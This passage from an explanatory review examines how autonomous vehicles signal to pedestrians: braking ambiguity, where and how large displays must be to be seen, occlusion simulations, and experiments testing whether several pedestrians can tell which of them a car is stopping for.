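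Pedestrians in different experiments gave different accounts of what they relied on. Most people in Nottingham said they had relied on the car's motion. In Xu and colleagues' experiment, 24 of 32 participants said they had relied mainly on explicit signals, nearly all of them visual, and only three on motion alone. Xu's participants were in virtual reality and knew that they were in an experiment, whereas the Nottingham pedestrians were on their way somewhere. Tran and colleagues note the same pattern across the field, with virtual reality tending to produce clear results in favour of displays and Wizard-of-Oz studies more mixed ones. They also note that most publicly documented AV fleets in China appear to run without dedicated displays.

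### For whom is the car stopping?

On the street with three pedestrians, early braking is useful to everyone. A can see the car slowing and wait until it has almost stopped. C can see the same thing over the roof of the human-driven car, but can't tell from the AV's motion what the human-driven car will do.

B has the hardest task. B can see that the AV is slowing, but also has to work out whether it will stop before reaching B or after passing B. Suppose the AV starts to brake from 50 km/h when it is 24 m from B. It would have to brake at 3 m/s² to stop 2 m short of A, and at about 4.4 m/s² to stop 2 m short of B.

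| Time since braking began | If the AV is stopping for A | If the AV is stopping for B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second | 11.8 m from B, at 39 km/h | 12.4 m from B, at 34 km/h |
| 2 seconds | 2.4 m from B, at 28 km/h | 5.1 m from B, at 19 km/h |

After one second, B would have to notice a difference of 60 cm and 5 km/h in a car coming almost straight towards them. After two seconds, the difference is much clearer, but by then the AV is about to pass.

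Braking earlier and more gently helps only partly. At 2 m/s², the AV would pass B at 20 km/h instead of 25 km/h. But B would see it slowing for longer, which might strengthen the impression that it was stopping for B.

The AV could avoid the ambiguity by stopping before it reaches B, so that A and B could cross. It would then be 12 m from A, who might wonder whether it had stopped to let out a passenger. Stopping that far back would also be unnecessary if B did not intend to cross.

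The AV could also slow to 10 km/h before reaching B and continue to A at that speed. This would take about two seconds longer than steady braking. B would probably still think the AV was stopping for them, but the mistake would be less dangerous. Braking at 3 m/s², the AV needs only 1.3 m to stop from 10 km/h, compared with 8 m from 25 km/h.

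## Can pedestrians see the display from where they stand?

When B can't tell from the AV's motion whether it is stopping for B or for A, a display could make this clear, but only if B can see it in time. Of the 54 papers from 2014 to 2022 that Tran and colleagues reviewed, just five discussed whether people can see a message, while 30 discussed whether people can tell whom it is meant for.

A pedestrian may not be able to see a display clearly for four reasons. The display may face away from them, as one on the front of a car does once the car has passed. It may be at such a slant to them that the image looks squashed (foreshortening). Another vehicle or a lamp post may block the view. Or the display may be too small or too dim. These problems need different remedies, since a brighter panel doesn't help when a van is blocking the view.

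### How the view changes as the car approaches

The viewing angle is the angle between a person's line of sight and a line pointing straight out of the panel. At 0° the person sees the panel face on, and at 90° they see only its edge. The panel's apparent width is proportional to the cosine of this angle.

As before, A and B stand 3 m to the side of the AV's centre line, and each lane is 3.6 m wide. If C stands equally far back from the opposite kerb, C is 6.6 m to the side. The table shows how a flat panel on the front of the AV looks from each position. Its apparent width is given as a percentage of its width when seen face on from the same distance.

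| Distance before the car draws level | Angle for A or B | Width for A or B | Angle for C | Width for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | 4° | 100% | 9° | 99% |
| 10 m | 17° | 96% | 33° | 83% |
| 3 m | 45° | 71% | 66° | 41% |
| 2 m | 56° | 55% | 73° | 29% |
| 1 m | 72° | 32% | 81° | 15% |

The AV stops 2 m short of A, so A never sees the panel at more than 56°. If C stands directly opposite A, C sees it at 73° once the AV has stopped. B has the worst view because the AV drives past B. At the steady braking used earlier, B's view of the panel goes from 17° to edge-on in about 1.2 seconds, and B can't see it for the last 2.3 seconds before the AV stops.

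Foreshortening does less harm than these percentages suggest, because the car is also getting closer. The panel looks widest to A and B when the car is 3 m away, and even at 1 m it looks slightly wider than it did at 10 m. The letters look squashed but may still be readable. A recessed panel is a bigger problem. Vertical grille bars 2 cm deep and 3 cm apart would completely hide a panel behind them from anyone viewing it at an angle beyond 56°, as A does when the car stops.

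A panel on the front door has the opposite problem. If it is 2 m behind the nose of the car, B sees about 5% of its width when the car is 40 m away and 17% at 10 m, but sees it face on as the door passes. A panel set at 45° on the corner of the car is a good compromise. Anyone between straight ahead and directly alongside sees at least 71% of its width, although people on the other side of the car need a second panel.

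### Letters large enough to read

The smallest letter that a person with normal sight can read spans 5 arcminutes, or one twelfth of a degree. At 40 m, that letter is about 6 cm high. Forty metres is a useful distance to design for, because Dey and colleagues found in an eye-tracking experiment that pedestrians became unwilling to cross once a vehicle was about that close.

Six centimetres is the minimum letter height for someone with normal sight, and only if the letter is sharp, high-contrast and still. Someone with 20/40 vision needs letters twice as high. If comfortable reading requires three times the minimum for normal sight, the letters must be about 17 cm high, and the word "STOPPING" would be about 1.1 m wide. That would fit across a windscreen but not on many grilles.

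*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* assesses designs including a bumper panel with letters 3 inches (7.6 cm) high. A person with normal sight could just make them out from 52 m, and a person with 20/40 vision from 26 m. Even to someone with normal sight, the letters would appear three times the smallest legible size only when the car was about 17 m away. By then, an AV stopping for A from 50 km/h would have been braking for 1.4 seconds, so the word would mostly confirm that the car was slowing, which A could already see.

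People only have to notice that a pulsing band is getting brighter and dimmer, so lights have an advantage at long range.

### Brightness and sunlight

A diffuse panel, which scatters light evenly, looks equally bright from every direction, although it looks narrower from the side. Many LEDs have lenses that send most of their light forwards, so people to the side see a dimmer signal.

Before comparing light bars on two cars, Rossi-Alvarez, Grove and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Highly Automated Vehicle (L4/5 AV) External Communication*, had to correct for differences in how brightness varied with viewing angle. They measured brightness from 2 m away, at angles from straight ahead to about 90°. One car's bar spread its light evenly, while the other's sent more of it forwards. They 3D-printed diffusers for the second car and adjusted its voltage until the bars in the two grilles matched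 to within 1% on average, at angles up to about 68°. The bars at the top of the windscreens matched to within 15%. Diffusers can therefore even out brightness across viewing angles, but they spread the same light over a wider area, so keeping the signal equally bright from the front takes more power.

Sunlight reduces a display's contrast. Suppose a display has a dark cover that reflects 5% of the light falling on it. In direct sunlight of 100,000 lux, the cover has a brightness of about 1,600 candela per square metre even when the display is off. If the display adds 1,500 when lit, it looks only about twice as bright as when it is off. Under an overcast sky of 10,000 lux, the same display looks about ten times as bright lit as it does off.

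Horn, Madigan and colleagues (2023), in *Pedestrians’ perceptions of automated vehicle movements and light-based eHMIs*, tested a light with a peak luminance of about 1,500 candela per square metre in daylight. They installed it as a cyan band at the bottom of an automated Jeep's windscreen and covered the bonnet with dark material to reduce reflections. Twenty-four employees of the carmaker's research centre stood beside an Italian test track. When the Jeep, travelling at no more than 13 km/h, was about 10, 15 or 20 m away, they stepped forward, turned to face it and raised an arm as soon as they could see the light.

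In one version, the whole band pulsed. In the other, a lit block 35 cm wide moved along the band to follow the pedestrian. At the two longer distances, participants saw the block when the car was significantly further away. Horn and colleagues had expected the larger light to be easier to see. They suggest that people noticed the block because it moved and stood out against the dark band. The slow pulse of the full band may also have delayed people. Each cycle took 2.5 seconds and dimmed the light to 2% of its peak, so someone who turned while it was dim had to wait for it to brighten again.

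Neither light changed how soon people felt safe to cross or how soon they noticed the car slowing. The experiment shows that people can see a band like this from up to about 20 m in daylight. But an AV stopping for A from 50 km/h starts to brake 34 m away, and Horn and colleagues did not test the light at that distance.

### What other vehicles hide

C has to look past the human-driven car. Suppose that car is 1.45 m high and C's eyes are 1.6 m above the road. As the car passes, C can see any part of the AV's near side above about 1.36 m, which leaves little more than the roof and anything mounted on it. A child whose eyes are 1.2 m above the road could see only what is above about 1.9 m, so most of a roof display would be hidden. If the human-driven vehicle were a van 1.9 m high, even an adult couldn't see any part of the AV below about 2.6 m.

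C may be able to see through the other car's windows, which these figures don't account for. A moving car also blocks the view only briefly. At 50 km/h, a car 4.5 m long crosses C's line of sight in about 0.3 seconds. Parked cars and queues block the view for longer.

Queues hide the fronts of cars much more than their sides. Suppose cars are standing 1.6 m apart and a pedestrian is 3 m to the side of their centre line. From 10 m ahead, the pedestrian can see only the nearest 40 cm of a car's front, because the car ahead of it hides the rest. From 20 m, they can see about 18 cm. The queue doesn't hide the near side of the car, but that side looks very narrow from this angle. When cars are moving at 50 km/h with two seconds between them, the gap is 28 m and the problem largely disappears.

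Troel-Madec and colleagues examined a stationary queue in *eHMI positioning for autonomous vehicle/pedestrians interaction* (2019). According to the *Analytical Study on the Exposedness of Potential Positions for External Human-Machine Interfaces*, they placed three virtual cars in a line beside the pavement, each in its own colour, with different shades for the front, sides and back. A virtual camera photographed the cars from many points on the pavement, at five heights representing children, teenagers and adults. The team then used the coloured pixels to work out which parts were visible.

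The sides were visible most consistently, so the team chose the front doors and windscreen frame for its prototype. This placement suits a traffic jam, where people weave between stationary cars, but it suits A less well, because A needs to know what the AV will do while it is still far away and its doors are almost edge-on.

### Fifteen vehicles on a simulated street

The *Analytical Study* (Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon, 2025) tested whether the result held for other vehicles and positions. It simulated 15 vehicles, from a motorcycle to a double-decker bus, on a two-lane street with alleys, bollards and lamp posts. The measured vehicle could be in either lane or coming out of an alley. Up to seven copies of it occupied other positions and blocked the view.

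The virtual camera was placed at up to ten points on one pavement, at heights of 1.0, 1.2, 1.4, 1.6 and 1.8 m. At each height and in each direction, the software sent out 14,400 rays in a grid 160 wide and 90 high. If a ray hit the measured vehicle first, the software added one to the count for that point on the bodywork. It added at most one per view, so that a nearby vehicle wouldn't get a higher count just because more rays hit it. The final count is the point's exposedness, which is how often it has a clear line of sight to a pedestrian.

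The researchers ran 19 set-ups for each vehicle at each of three distance ranges, making 57 scenarios. They divided the counts into eight levels, from 0 to 7, relative to the most exposed point on the same vehicle. They then gave each part of the vehicle the level of its most exposed point. The table shows the three parts with the highest averages across all vehicles and directions of travel.

| Distance from the pedestrian | Highest | Second | Third |
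|---|---|---|---|
| 0–5 m | Front wings, 2.15 | Front wheels, 1.97 | Front doors, 1.33 |
| 5–25 m | Front wheels, 4.35 | Front wings, 4.07 | Headlights, 3.73 |
| 25–75 m | Rear wheels, 2.35 | Front wheels, 1.48 | Headlights, 1.43 |

The rows are not comparable, partly because vehicles in the far lane were almost never within 5 m of the camera and so scored close to zero in the first row. Within each row, the front corners did well, as expected from the queue calculation. The windscreen did less well than its popularity with designers might suggest. When the vehicle was 5 to 25 m away in the far lane, the windscreen stood out only on the motorhome and the two buses.

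The high score for rear wheels at long range may be partly an artefact. The software measured the distance to each point on the vehicle separately, so when a car's nose was 23 m away, only its rear half counted towards the 25–75 m range. The rays were also about 60 cm apart at 50 m, so they could easily miss a mirror or a headlight.

Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon advise against putting displays on wheels because they would be expensive and high kerbs and puddles can hide them. They also worry that a display on the headlights would compete with the turn signals. They therefore recommend pairs chosen from the windscreen, front wings and side mirrors, even though wheels scored highest.

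The street had no parked cars, which often block a pedestrian's view. The blocking vehicles were stationary and mostly 1 to 1.6 m apart, so the results apply more to congestion than to free-flowing traffic.

### A moving pickup truck

In *Using Unwrapped Full Color Space Recording to Measure the Exposedness*, Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon (2026) simulated a Ford F-150 pickup driving through a digital copy of a test town in Michigan, with no other vehicles present. In four three-second animations, the truck came round a corner and stopped at a junction, approaching the pedestrian from the left, the right, ahead or behind.

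To record more detail than rays allow, they covered the truck with an image of 16.8 million pixels, each a different colour, so that every colour in a picture of the truck identified one spot on its surface. Two cameras, set 1.75 m above the ground to represent a pair of eyes, turned to follow the truck and took 362 pictures of each approach. A second image labelled the parts of the truck so that the software could add up the results automatically.

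The researchers calculated three figures for each part. The total is the sum of the counts for all the spots on the part, which favours large parts. The peak is the count for the part's most visible spot. The average is the total divided by the number of spots. The table gives averages for the most relevant parts. A dash means that the part was not among the leading parts for that approach.

| Part | From the left | From the right | From ahead | From behind |
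|---|---|---|---|---|
| Windscreen | 62.7 | 11.8 | 16.1 | – |
| Front wing on the more visible side | 51.5 | 4.8 | 12.3 | 30.8 |
| Grille | 49.9 | 12.1 | 15.6 | – |
| Bumper | 37.5 | 9.4 | 11.8 | 13.4 |
| Bonnet | 27.4 | 3.2 | 5.1 | 7.5 |

The truck came closest to the pedestrian when it approached from the left, which helps explain the high figures in that column. When the truck is far away, one camera pixel covers many spots on its surface but records the colour of only one. The averages therefore depend on both how large a part looks and whether anything hides it. A panel has to look large enough to read, so these averages are a better guide for panels than a simple line-of-sight count.

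Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon recommend using the windscreen and the front wings together. The case for the wings is strong, because at least one wing was among the top five parts by average and by peak in every approach. The windscreen had the highest or second-highest average in three approaches, but it was not among the leaders when the truck came from behind, while the side windows and doors did well. Using both makes sense partly because at least one wing still ranked in the top five in that approach.

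The grille did about as well as the windscreen in this simulation. The researchers still recommend the windscreen because their earlier simulations and the 2019 study showed that other vehicles tend to hide the grille and bumper.

The two cameras were 11 cm apart, whereas adult eyes are usually about 6.3 cm apart. The researchers calculated the 11 cm by applying an age-based formula to the median American age of 39. But the study they cite for the formula measured people from one month to 19 years old, so they appear to have extended a childhood growth curve into middle age. The error probably matters little, because it lets each camera see only about 2.4 cm further round an obstacle than a real eye would. Using a single eye height is a bigger limitation, because a small child can't see the top of a pickup's bonnet at all. The results for the bonnet therefore apply only to taller people.

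### Why the simulations rank parts differently

The studies disagree mostly because they differed in which vehicles blocked the view. In Troel-Madec's study, the cars stood in a queue and each hid the front of the one behind, so the sides were the most visible. The 2025 simulation included both queues and empty streets, and the front corners were the most visible. With nothing in front of the pickup, its bumper, grille and bonnet had some of the highest visibility totals.

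Ranking parts by their most visible spot can give a different order from ranking them by average visibility. When the pickup came from the left, the most visible spot was on the bonnet and appeared in 189 of the 362 pictures, but the bonnet's average was less than half the windscreen's. A small lamp could go on that spot, but a panel has to cover a wider area, much of which the pedestrian would rarely see. The 2025 rankings use only the best spot on each part, so they are more useful for placing lamps than panels.

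The average has its own bias against the wheels, because it depends on how many pixels of the coloured image cover each part. One front wheel rim took up about 158,000 pixels, while the much larger windscreen took up about 49,000. When the truck came from ahead, the rim's average was only 0.85, but this doesn't mean that the wheel was hidden, because its peak was 92, higher than the windscreen's 63.

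None of the simulations measured whether a person could read a message. They left out rain, darkness and reflections, although a windscreen often reflects the sky. They also assumed that the pedestrian was looking in the right direction.

### Scoring a display's position

*Defining an Evaluation Method for External Human-Machine Interfaces* turns the 2025 simulation into a score. Its 223 questions cover seven categories, including positioning and readability, each worth up to 10 points. For positioning, the researchers simulated an SUV in 11 arrangements, viewed by pedestrians or other drivers. A part counts as visible in an arrangement if at least one point on it reaches 50% of the highest count on the vehicle.

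The front wings passed in seven of the 11 arrangements, the headlights and bonnet in six, the front bumper in five and the windscreen in two. These numbers cover all the purposes a display might have, so they are not a ranking for pedestrians alone. The roof passed only when the vehicle was driving away. That is weak evidence about roof displays, because the simulation measured the flat roof panel, not a sign standing on top of it.

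The 50% threshold is lenient, since a whole windscreen can pass if one corner is exposed. It is also relative to the car's least hidden part, even when other vehicles hide most of the car, so a part that passes may be visible to pedestrians less than half the time.

The readability questions cover some of what the simulations leave out. They concern whether people can read the display in light ranging from 0.0001 lux on an overcast, moonless night to 130,000 lux in full sun, in three levels of rain and three of fog, and at ten distances. A display also earns a point for every 10° of viewing angle at which people can see and read all of it.

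Giving each 10° the same value is simple, but pedestrians don't view displays from all angles equally. A sees the front panel at less than 20° until the AV is about 8 m away, so a display that is hard to read face on would be much worse for A than one that fades beyond 60°. A bigger difficulty is that researchers often know too little about how readable eHMIs are, as Gonzalez-Belmonte and Kwon concluded when they tried the method on four displays.

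### Where people look

People can miss a display that is in plain view if they are looking at another part of the car. In an eye-tracking experiment by Dey and colleagues, participants stood on a pavement and indicated whether they would cross as vehicles approached. They looked first at the car's bumper and later at its windscreen. *Distance-based eHMIs for the Interaction between Automated Vehicles and Pedestrians* puts the main shift at about 25 m and suggests that people first check whether the car is slowing, then look for the driver to find out whether the driver has seen them.

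The *Analytical Study* describes two more experiments. De Winter and colleagues tracked people's eyes as they walked around a busy car park. Most looked at the front, back and wheels of vehicles, where movement shows, and many also looked at the windscreen. Because people met cars from so many directions, the researchers concluded that a display should be visible from all sides. Guo and colleagues showed people videos of a car with one of six displays on its grille, windscreen or roof. Viewers looked longest at the windscreen, followed closely by the grille, but position made little difference to how well the displays worked.

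*Eye tracking for identification of effective External Human Machine interfaces*, a student project at Delft University of Technology, compared five display positions. Participants held down the space bar whenever they felt safe to cross. Displays on the roof, windscreen and grille tied for first, followed by a projection on the road. A display above the wheels did worst, but still better than no display.

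That last result appears to conflict with the simulations, in which the front wings did well. Foreshortening probably explains the difference. A point on the wing can have a clear line of sight to a pedestrian 40 m ahead, so a simulation that counts rays will record it as exposed. But if a display there faces sideways, the pedestrian sees only a thin sliver of it. The wings are therefore a poor place for a car's only display, though they are a good place for a second one that people can see as the car passes.

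A display's position on the car probably matters less at long range because the parts of a distant car appear close together. If the bumper is 80 cm below the middle of the windscreen, the two are less than 2° apart at 25 m, so a pedestrian looking at one can easily notice a light on the other. At 5 m they are 9° apart. The pedestrian can still notice a flashing light at that angle, but has to look directly at a word to read it.

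### Watching two cars at once

Rossi-Alvarez and colleagues tested their light bars on a closed track in Virginia, with 40 participants aged 18 to 55. Two cars had light bars in the grille and at the top of the windscreen, and their drivers were hidden in seat costumes. A steady bar meant the car was driving. Light moving from the ends to the middle meant it was about to stop, and three blinks meant it was about to set off again. Nobody explained the patterns to the participants.

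Each participant took part in 18 trials, ten as a pedestrian and eight as a passenger in a third car. In most of the pedestrian trials, they stepped into a marked box when they would have crossed and stepped out if they changed their mind. The researchers changed the position and colour of the lights between trials and asked participants afterwards what they had noticed.

Participants needed more than 12 trials before they began to understand the patterns. By the end of the session, 25 of the 40 understood all three patterns. The three blinks were the hardest to learn because they ended so quickly that people missed them while turning their heads from one car to the other. Missing them is worrying because they warn that a stationary car is about to move.

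Many participants watched whichever car seemed more dangerous and ignored the other. The researchers suggest that this may be why people looked at the cars less often when both crossed their path (1.8 glances on average) than when only one did (2.2). But the two-car average includes a scenario with a right turn, in which people glanced much less than in any other. When both cars drove straight across their path, people looked more often than when only one did. So the glance counts don't support the explanation, although participants' own accounts do. The researchers counted head movements because the cameras were not clear enough to track people's eyes.

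Participants preferred the windscreen bars to the grille bars because they usually looked there for a driver and there were fewer other lights nearby. Chrome and headlights made the grille bars hard to pick out, and some people took them for decoration. Almost everyone missed the thin white grille bar at some point, and some blamed the sun or their viewing angle. The thin white windscreen bar blended into the roofline. Participants liked the thick white bar best in both positions.

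Yet neither position nor colour had a significant effect on whether people chose to cross. Participants' decisions also didn't change once they had learned what the lights meant. They may have relied on the cars' movements throughout, which was easy because the cars slowed to 10 mph well before the junction and stopped for five seconds. The drivers switched the light patterns by hand, so the timing probably varied. All the trials took place in dry weather and daylight.

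In a follow-up experiment, *Allusion 2* (Rossi-Alvarez, Klauer and colleagues, 2024), the team showed the bars only on the windscreen, in white or amber, and reduced the number of patterns from three to two. With fewer patterns, a pedestrian who looks away has less to miss, but the car can't convey as much information.

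## Do pedestrians know which of them is being addressed?

Two pedestrians can both see an AV's display clearly and still not know which of them it is meant for. Tran and colleagues found this concern in 30 of the 54 papers in their scoping review. Only 16 of the papers report experiments with several vehicles or several pedestrians, which means much of the concern is based on argument rather than experiments.

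Tran and colleagues' scoping review surveys what researchers have discussed, without trying to combine their results. Their search of four databases up to October 2022 returned 1,305 entries. One researcher screened these and sorted the problems raised in the remaining papers into seven issues. Besides unclear recipients and visibility, these were information overload (15 papers), safety across several lanes (14), the influence of groups (5), sounds that people can't make out (3) and privacy (1). The review kept papers that made similar points in order to track how much attention each issue was getting. The counts show how often researchers mention a problem and don't measure how serious it is.

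Five of the 16 experiments had several vehicles but no other pedestrian. Four put the participant in a group, whose members tend to respond to a car together. The other seven had separate pedestrians near the same road, like A, B and C.

### A second pedestrian across the road

*Evaluating Autonomous Vehicle External Communication Using a Multi-Pedestrian VR Simulator* (Tran, Parker and colleagues, 2024) describes one of the seven, by Dietrich and colleagues. In virtual reality, a participant had to cross a road while an AV signalled to a computer-controlled pedestrian on the opposite side that it was safe to cross. When the AV used an undirected light, participants were likely to think the signal applied to them. Dietrich and colleagues recommended that AVs either aim their signals or give none and let pedestrians decide from the vehicle's movement.

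This seems to conflict with the shared-space study described earlier, in which most people noticed a light but didn't think it was for them. The task may explain the difference. Dietrich's participants had been asked to cross and were waiting for a chance, whereas someone walking through a shared space may not expect a car to signal to them.

Wrongly feeling addressed is dangerous for a pedestrian whom the AV will pass before it stops. Dietrich's participants were not in that position. If two pedestrians stand directly opposite each other, an AV that stops for one also stops for the other, so the mistake endangers neither of them in the AV's own lane.

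Text doesn't solve the problem either. In a virtual-reality experiment included in the scoping review, text on the AV's windscreen was less clear when another pedestrian was on the opposite side.

### Neighbours on the same pavement

Wilbrink, Nuttelmann and Oehl (2021), in *Scaling up Automated Vehicles’ eHMI Communication Designs to Interactions with Multiple Pedestrians*, used online videos of an AV with a light band all the way round that showed its intention, with a static band, or with no band. Other pedestrians stood in various positions on both sides of the road. In the preliminary results, participants crossed more often, were more certain of their decisions and felt more addressed when the band showed the AV's intention.

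Participants were less willing to cross when other pedestrians were present than when they were alone with the AV, which is reasonable because the AV might be slowing down for someone else. The band's effect on feeling addressed is ambiguous. The band shines in every direction, so if it makes one pedestrian feel more addressed, it probably does the same to the others.

Dey, van Vastenhoven and colleagues (2021) studied B's problem more directly in *Towards Scalable eHMIs*. In virtual reality, each participant stood on the pavement 10 m from a computer-controlled pedestrian on the same side of the road, the same spacing as between A and B. The AV stopped for one or the other, and the researchers compared four designs based on a light band. According to Tran and colleagues, the displays generally made participants more willing to cross, even when the AV was stopping for the other pedestrian.

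One design added a crossing projected onto the road, with arrows that showed in advance where the AV would stop. With this design, participants were less willing to cross when the AV was stopping for somebody else, and found it easier to tell whom it was stopping for.

Colley, Britten and Rukzio (2023) tested a more complicated scene. Their participants used a web browser to cross a four-lane street, either alone or with computer-controlled pedestrians 5 m to their left and 5 m to their right. An AV could stop for any of the three, and the researchers compared nine designs. Participants were least comfortable when the AV drove past them and stopped for the person on their right. In that situation, they were less willing to cross, felt less safe and were less satisfied with the encounter.

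Being less willing to cross is the right response in that situation. With the closer spacing, a mistake would be less dangerous because the AV passes the first pedestrian more slowly. If it brakes at the steady 3 m/s² used earlier and stops 2 m short of the second pedestrian, it passes the first at 15 km/h when the two are 5 m apart, compared with 25 km/h when they are 10 m apart. However, the closer spacing also makes the two possible stopping points harder to tell apart.

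Marking the stopping point helped in this experiment too. According to Tran and colleagues, mental workload fell partly because the projected crossing appeared while the AV was still 10 m from the person it was stopping for.

### Why a true signal can mislead B

B can misread a pulsing band even when being careful. Suppose B sees an AV approaching and thinks there is a 50% chance that it will drive on, a 25% chance that it will stop for A and a 25% chance that it will stop for B. If the band pulses only when the AV is yielding, seeing it pulse rules out the first possibility but doesn't help B choose between the other two, so each rises to 50%.

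| What B sees | AV drives on | AV stops for A | AV stops for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Pulsing band | 0% | 50% | 50% |
| Pulsing band and a mark at A's crossing point | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The band doubles B's confidence that the AV is stopping for B, even though the AV is stopping for A. The signal is true and B reasons correctly from it, but B is now more likely to step out. This may be why Dey and colleagues found that displays made people more willing to cross when the AV was yielding to someone else.

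A mark on the road lets B tell the two remaining possibilities apart. B only has to judge whether the mark is in front of B or further along, not whom the AV is looking at or whether "you" refers to B. The percentages are made up, and a real pedestrian would also use the AV's speed, although that helps B little when the AV has just started braking.

The mark also has to appear early enough. On the street with A, B and C, an AV 10 m from A is level with B, so a crossing that appeared only at that distance, as in the browser experiment, would be too late to warn B. In that experiment the neighbours were 5 m apart, so the AV was still 5 m short of the participant when the crossing appeared.

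### Two people in the same virtual street

In all these experiments, a computer controlled the other pedestrians. Tran and colleagues instead put two people into the same virtual street. Each wore a headset and saw an avatar that copied the other's movements. Their study was also the first with several pedestrians to compare displays on the vehicle, in the kerb and in glasses.

The participants were paired with strangers and walked in separate halves of a studio, with a divider between them. In the simulation, they stood 10 m apart on the same pavement beside a two-way street without traffic lights or a marked crossing. One AV approached from the left at 50 km/h. Participants could cross or stay where they were.

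They tried four conditions:

- With no display, they had only the AV's movement to go by.
- On the vehicle, a turquoise light band on the bumper stayed steady while the AV was driving. Light swept inwards along it to show that the AV was yielding, and once the AV had stopped, it projected a green zebra crossing onto the road.
- In the kerb, the stretch beside each participant was red when it was unsafe to cross there and green when it was safe.
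- In simulated glasses, participants saw a stop hand and a danger warning, then "Safe to cross". When the AV stopped, a zebra crossing appeared that both people could see.

The kerb lights were a simplified version of Smart Curbs. They lit up only where someone was standing and switched directly from red to green, whereas in the original, a red stretch moved with each car.

Each participant met the AV five times in each condition. In four of these encounters, the AV stopped for either the participant or the other person, and the participant stood in either A's position or B's, which was nearer the approaching AV. In the fifth, the AV didn't stop for anyone, which made it less predictable. The analysis leaves out the fifth encounter and covers 400 attempts to cross by 25 people.

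The AV began to brake at 40 m and slowed at 2.4 m/s². The kerb lights and glasses also responded at 40 m, but the light band started to sweep only at 20 m. Tran and colleagues delayed the sweep so that participants would watch the AV's movement first, because earlier experiments had shown that lights could encourage the wrong person to cross.

The delay gives B very little time. If the 20 m is measured from A, the light begins to sweep when the AV is 10 m from B and still travelling at 35 km/h. The AV passes B about 1.2 seconds later at 25 km/h. Two participants misread the sweep and started to cross too early, then found that the AV wasn't stopping for them.

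The projected crossing couldn't prevent this mistake, because it appeared only once the AV had stopped, and by then the AV had already passed B. Dey and colleagues had used arrows to show the stopping point in advance. Tran and colleagues left these out because they are difficult to project far ahead of a moving car, so their vehicle display lacked the part that would have been most useful to B.

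### When they set off

The researchers measured the time from when the AV began to brake until the participant stepped into the road. The table gives the averages in seconds.

| Participant's position and whom the AV stopped for | No display | Vehicle | Kerb | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B's position, for the participant | 10.95 | 8.00 | 6.20 | 6.28 |
| B's position, for the other person | 11.84 | 10.01 | 5.68 | 7.28 |
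| A's position, for the participant | 8.21 | 8.24 | 5.64 | 7.16 |
| A's position, for the other person | 8.88 | 8.45 | 8.36 | 9.04 |

Across all four situations, participants set off 3.5 seconds sooner with the kerb lights than with no display, and 2.5 seconds sooner with the glasses. They set off 1.3 seconds sooner with the vehicle display than with no display, but this difference was not statistically significant. They set off 2.2 seconds sooner with the kerb lights than with the vehicle display.

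The vehicle display was slower partly because it came on late. An AV braking at 2.4 m/s² from 50 km/h takes about 1.7 seconds to travel from 40 m to 20 m. That is longer than the average 1.2-second gap between the vehicle display and the glasses, and most of the gap between the vehicle display and the kerb lights. If the vehicle display had come on earlier, it might have been as quick as the other two, but it might also have misled more people.

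The late start is a less convincing explanation in B's position when the AV stopped for the other person. Participants there were 4.3 seconds faster with the kerb lights, more than twice the head start. By this calculation, the AV passed B about 2.9 seconds after it began to brake, and B could then cross behind it. Participants took almost nine more seconds to set off with no display, and less than three with the kerb lights.

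Setting off sooner is an improvement only if it is safe. Nobody was hit in any of the 400 attempts. One participant was hit when the AV didn't stop for anyone and there was no display, but she said she had stepped out to test it and would never do so in real life.

In eight of the 400 attempts, participants decided not to cross. Five of these refusals came from two people who, with no display, couldn't be sure what a stationary AV would do next. The other three happened with the vehicle display, always when the AV had stopped for the other pedestrian. One participant refused twice because the projected crossing seemed so clearly aimed at the other pedestrian that he or she doubted the AV had noticed anyone else.

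So a signal that makes its recipient clear can leave other pedestrians unsure. B learns that the crossing is for A, but can't tell whether the AV has detected B and won't stop, or hasn't detected B at all. Five participants said that the vehicle display left nearby pedestrians unsure in this way. The uncertainty makes B cautious, which is safe but can leave people waiting when the road is clear.

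### Who felt addressed

After each set of five encounters, participants rated how strongly they felt that the AV's communication was directed at them rather than at someone else. They also rated how much work the task had been. At the end, they ranked the four conditions.

| Average | No display | Vehicle | Kerb | Glasses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling personally addressed, 1–5 | 2.40 | 3.56 | 3.52 | 3.96 |
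| Workload, 0–100 | 41.2 | 29.2 | 24.6 | 24.0 |
| Preference, 1 is best | 3.60 | 2.20 | 2.16 | 2.04 |

All three displays made people feel significantly more addressed than having no display did, but the differences between the displays were not significant. Only the kerb lights and glasses significantly reduced workload, and only the glasses significantly increased overall trust. Participants ranked having no display last and didn't clearly prefer any of the three displays.

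The ratings of feeling addressed are hard to interpret because each covers five encounters. The AV stopped for the participant in two of them, for the other person in two and for nobody in one. A perfectly clear display would have made participants feel strongly addressed when the AV stopped for them and not at all otherwise. A misleading display that made everyone feel addressed every time could score higher. Separate ratings for each encounter would have shown whether participants could tell when the AV was addressing them.

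In the interviews, 15 of the 25 participants commented on how well the glasses could address individuals, and one explained that a message in the glasses had to be for the wearer. Seven associated the projected crossing with a particular person. One participant described the crossing projected in front of them as "a pathway created for me".

The kerb lights showed whom the AV was stopping for by lighting one stretch red and the other green, which confused 15 participants. One person felt as if they were at a wide crossing with broken lights. Yet participants generally set off soonest with these lights. They may have acted on the colour beside them without understanding why their neighbour had a different one. A visible gap between the stretches, or separate markings for each, could perhaps avoid the confusion.

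Some confusion came from the AV's behaviour. Fifteen participants found it strange or worrying that it stopped for one pedestrian and not the other. One thought it should have stopped for both, and another suspected that it hadn't recognised them. The display can show which person the AV has chosen, but not why. Five participants said this bothered them less with the glasses, because they only had to wait for their own signal.

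### What the other person added

Twelve participants said the other pedestrian had influenced them, while nine reported little or no influence. Most comments about influence concerned encounters in which the AV stopped for the other person. Participants who hadn't received a clear signal felt safer setting off at the same time as the person who had.

Watching the other pedestrian can be a sensible way to use their knowledge. If the AV is stopping for A, and A sets off only once it has stopped, it has already passed B by then, so B can cross behind it. If it has stopped for B, it is at least 10 m from A, and A can infer from B's decision to cross that it has probably stopped. But this works only if the other person has understood the signal, and B would be in danger if A set off early. Tran and colleagues distinguish this deliberate observation from the less conscious copying that happens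 in groups.

Several participants relied less on their neighbour when the display was clear. One said that with the kerb lights or glasses they would simply cross, whether or not anyone else was there. Another still looked to the other person for confirmation because they didn't trust the automatic assistance.

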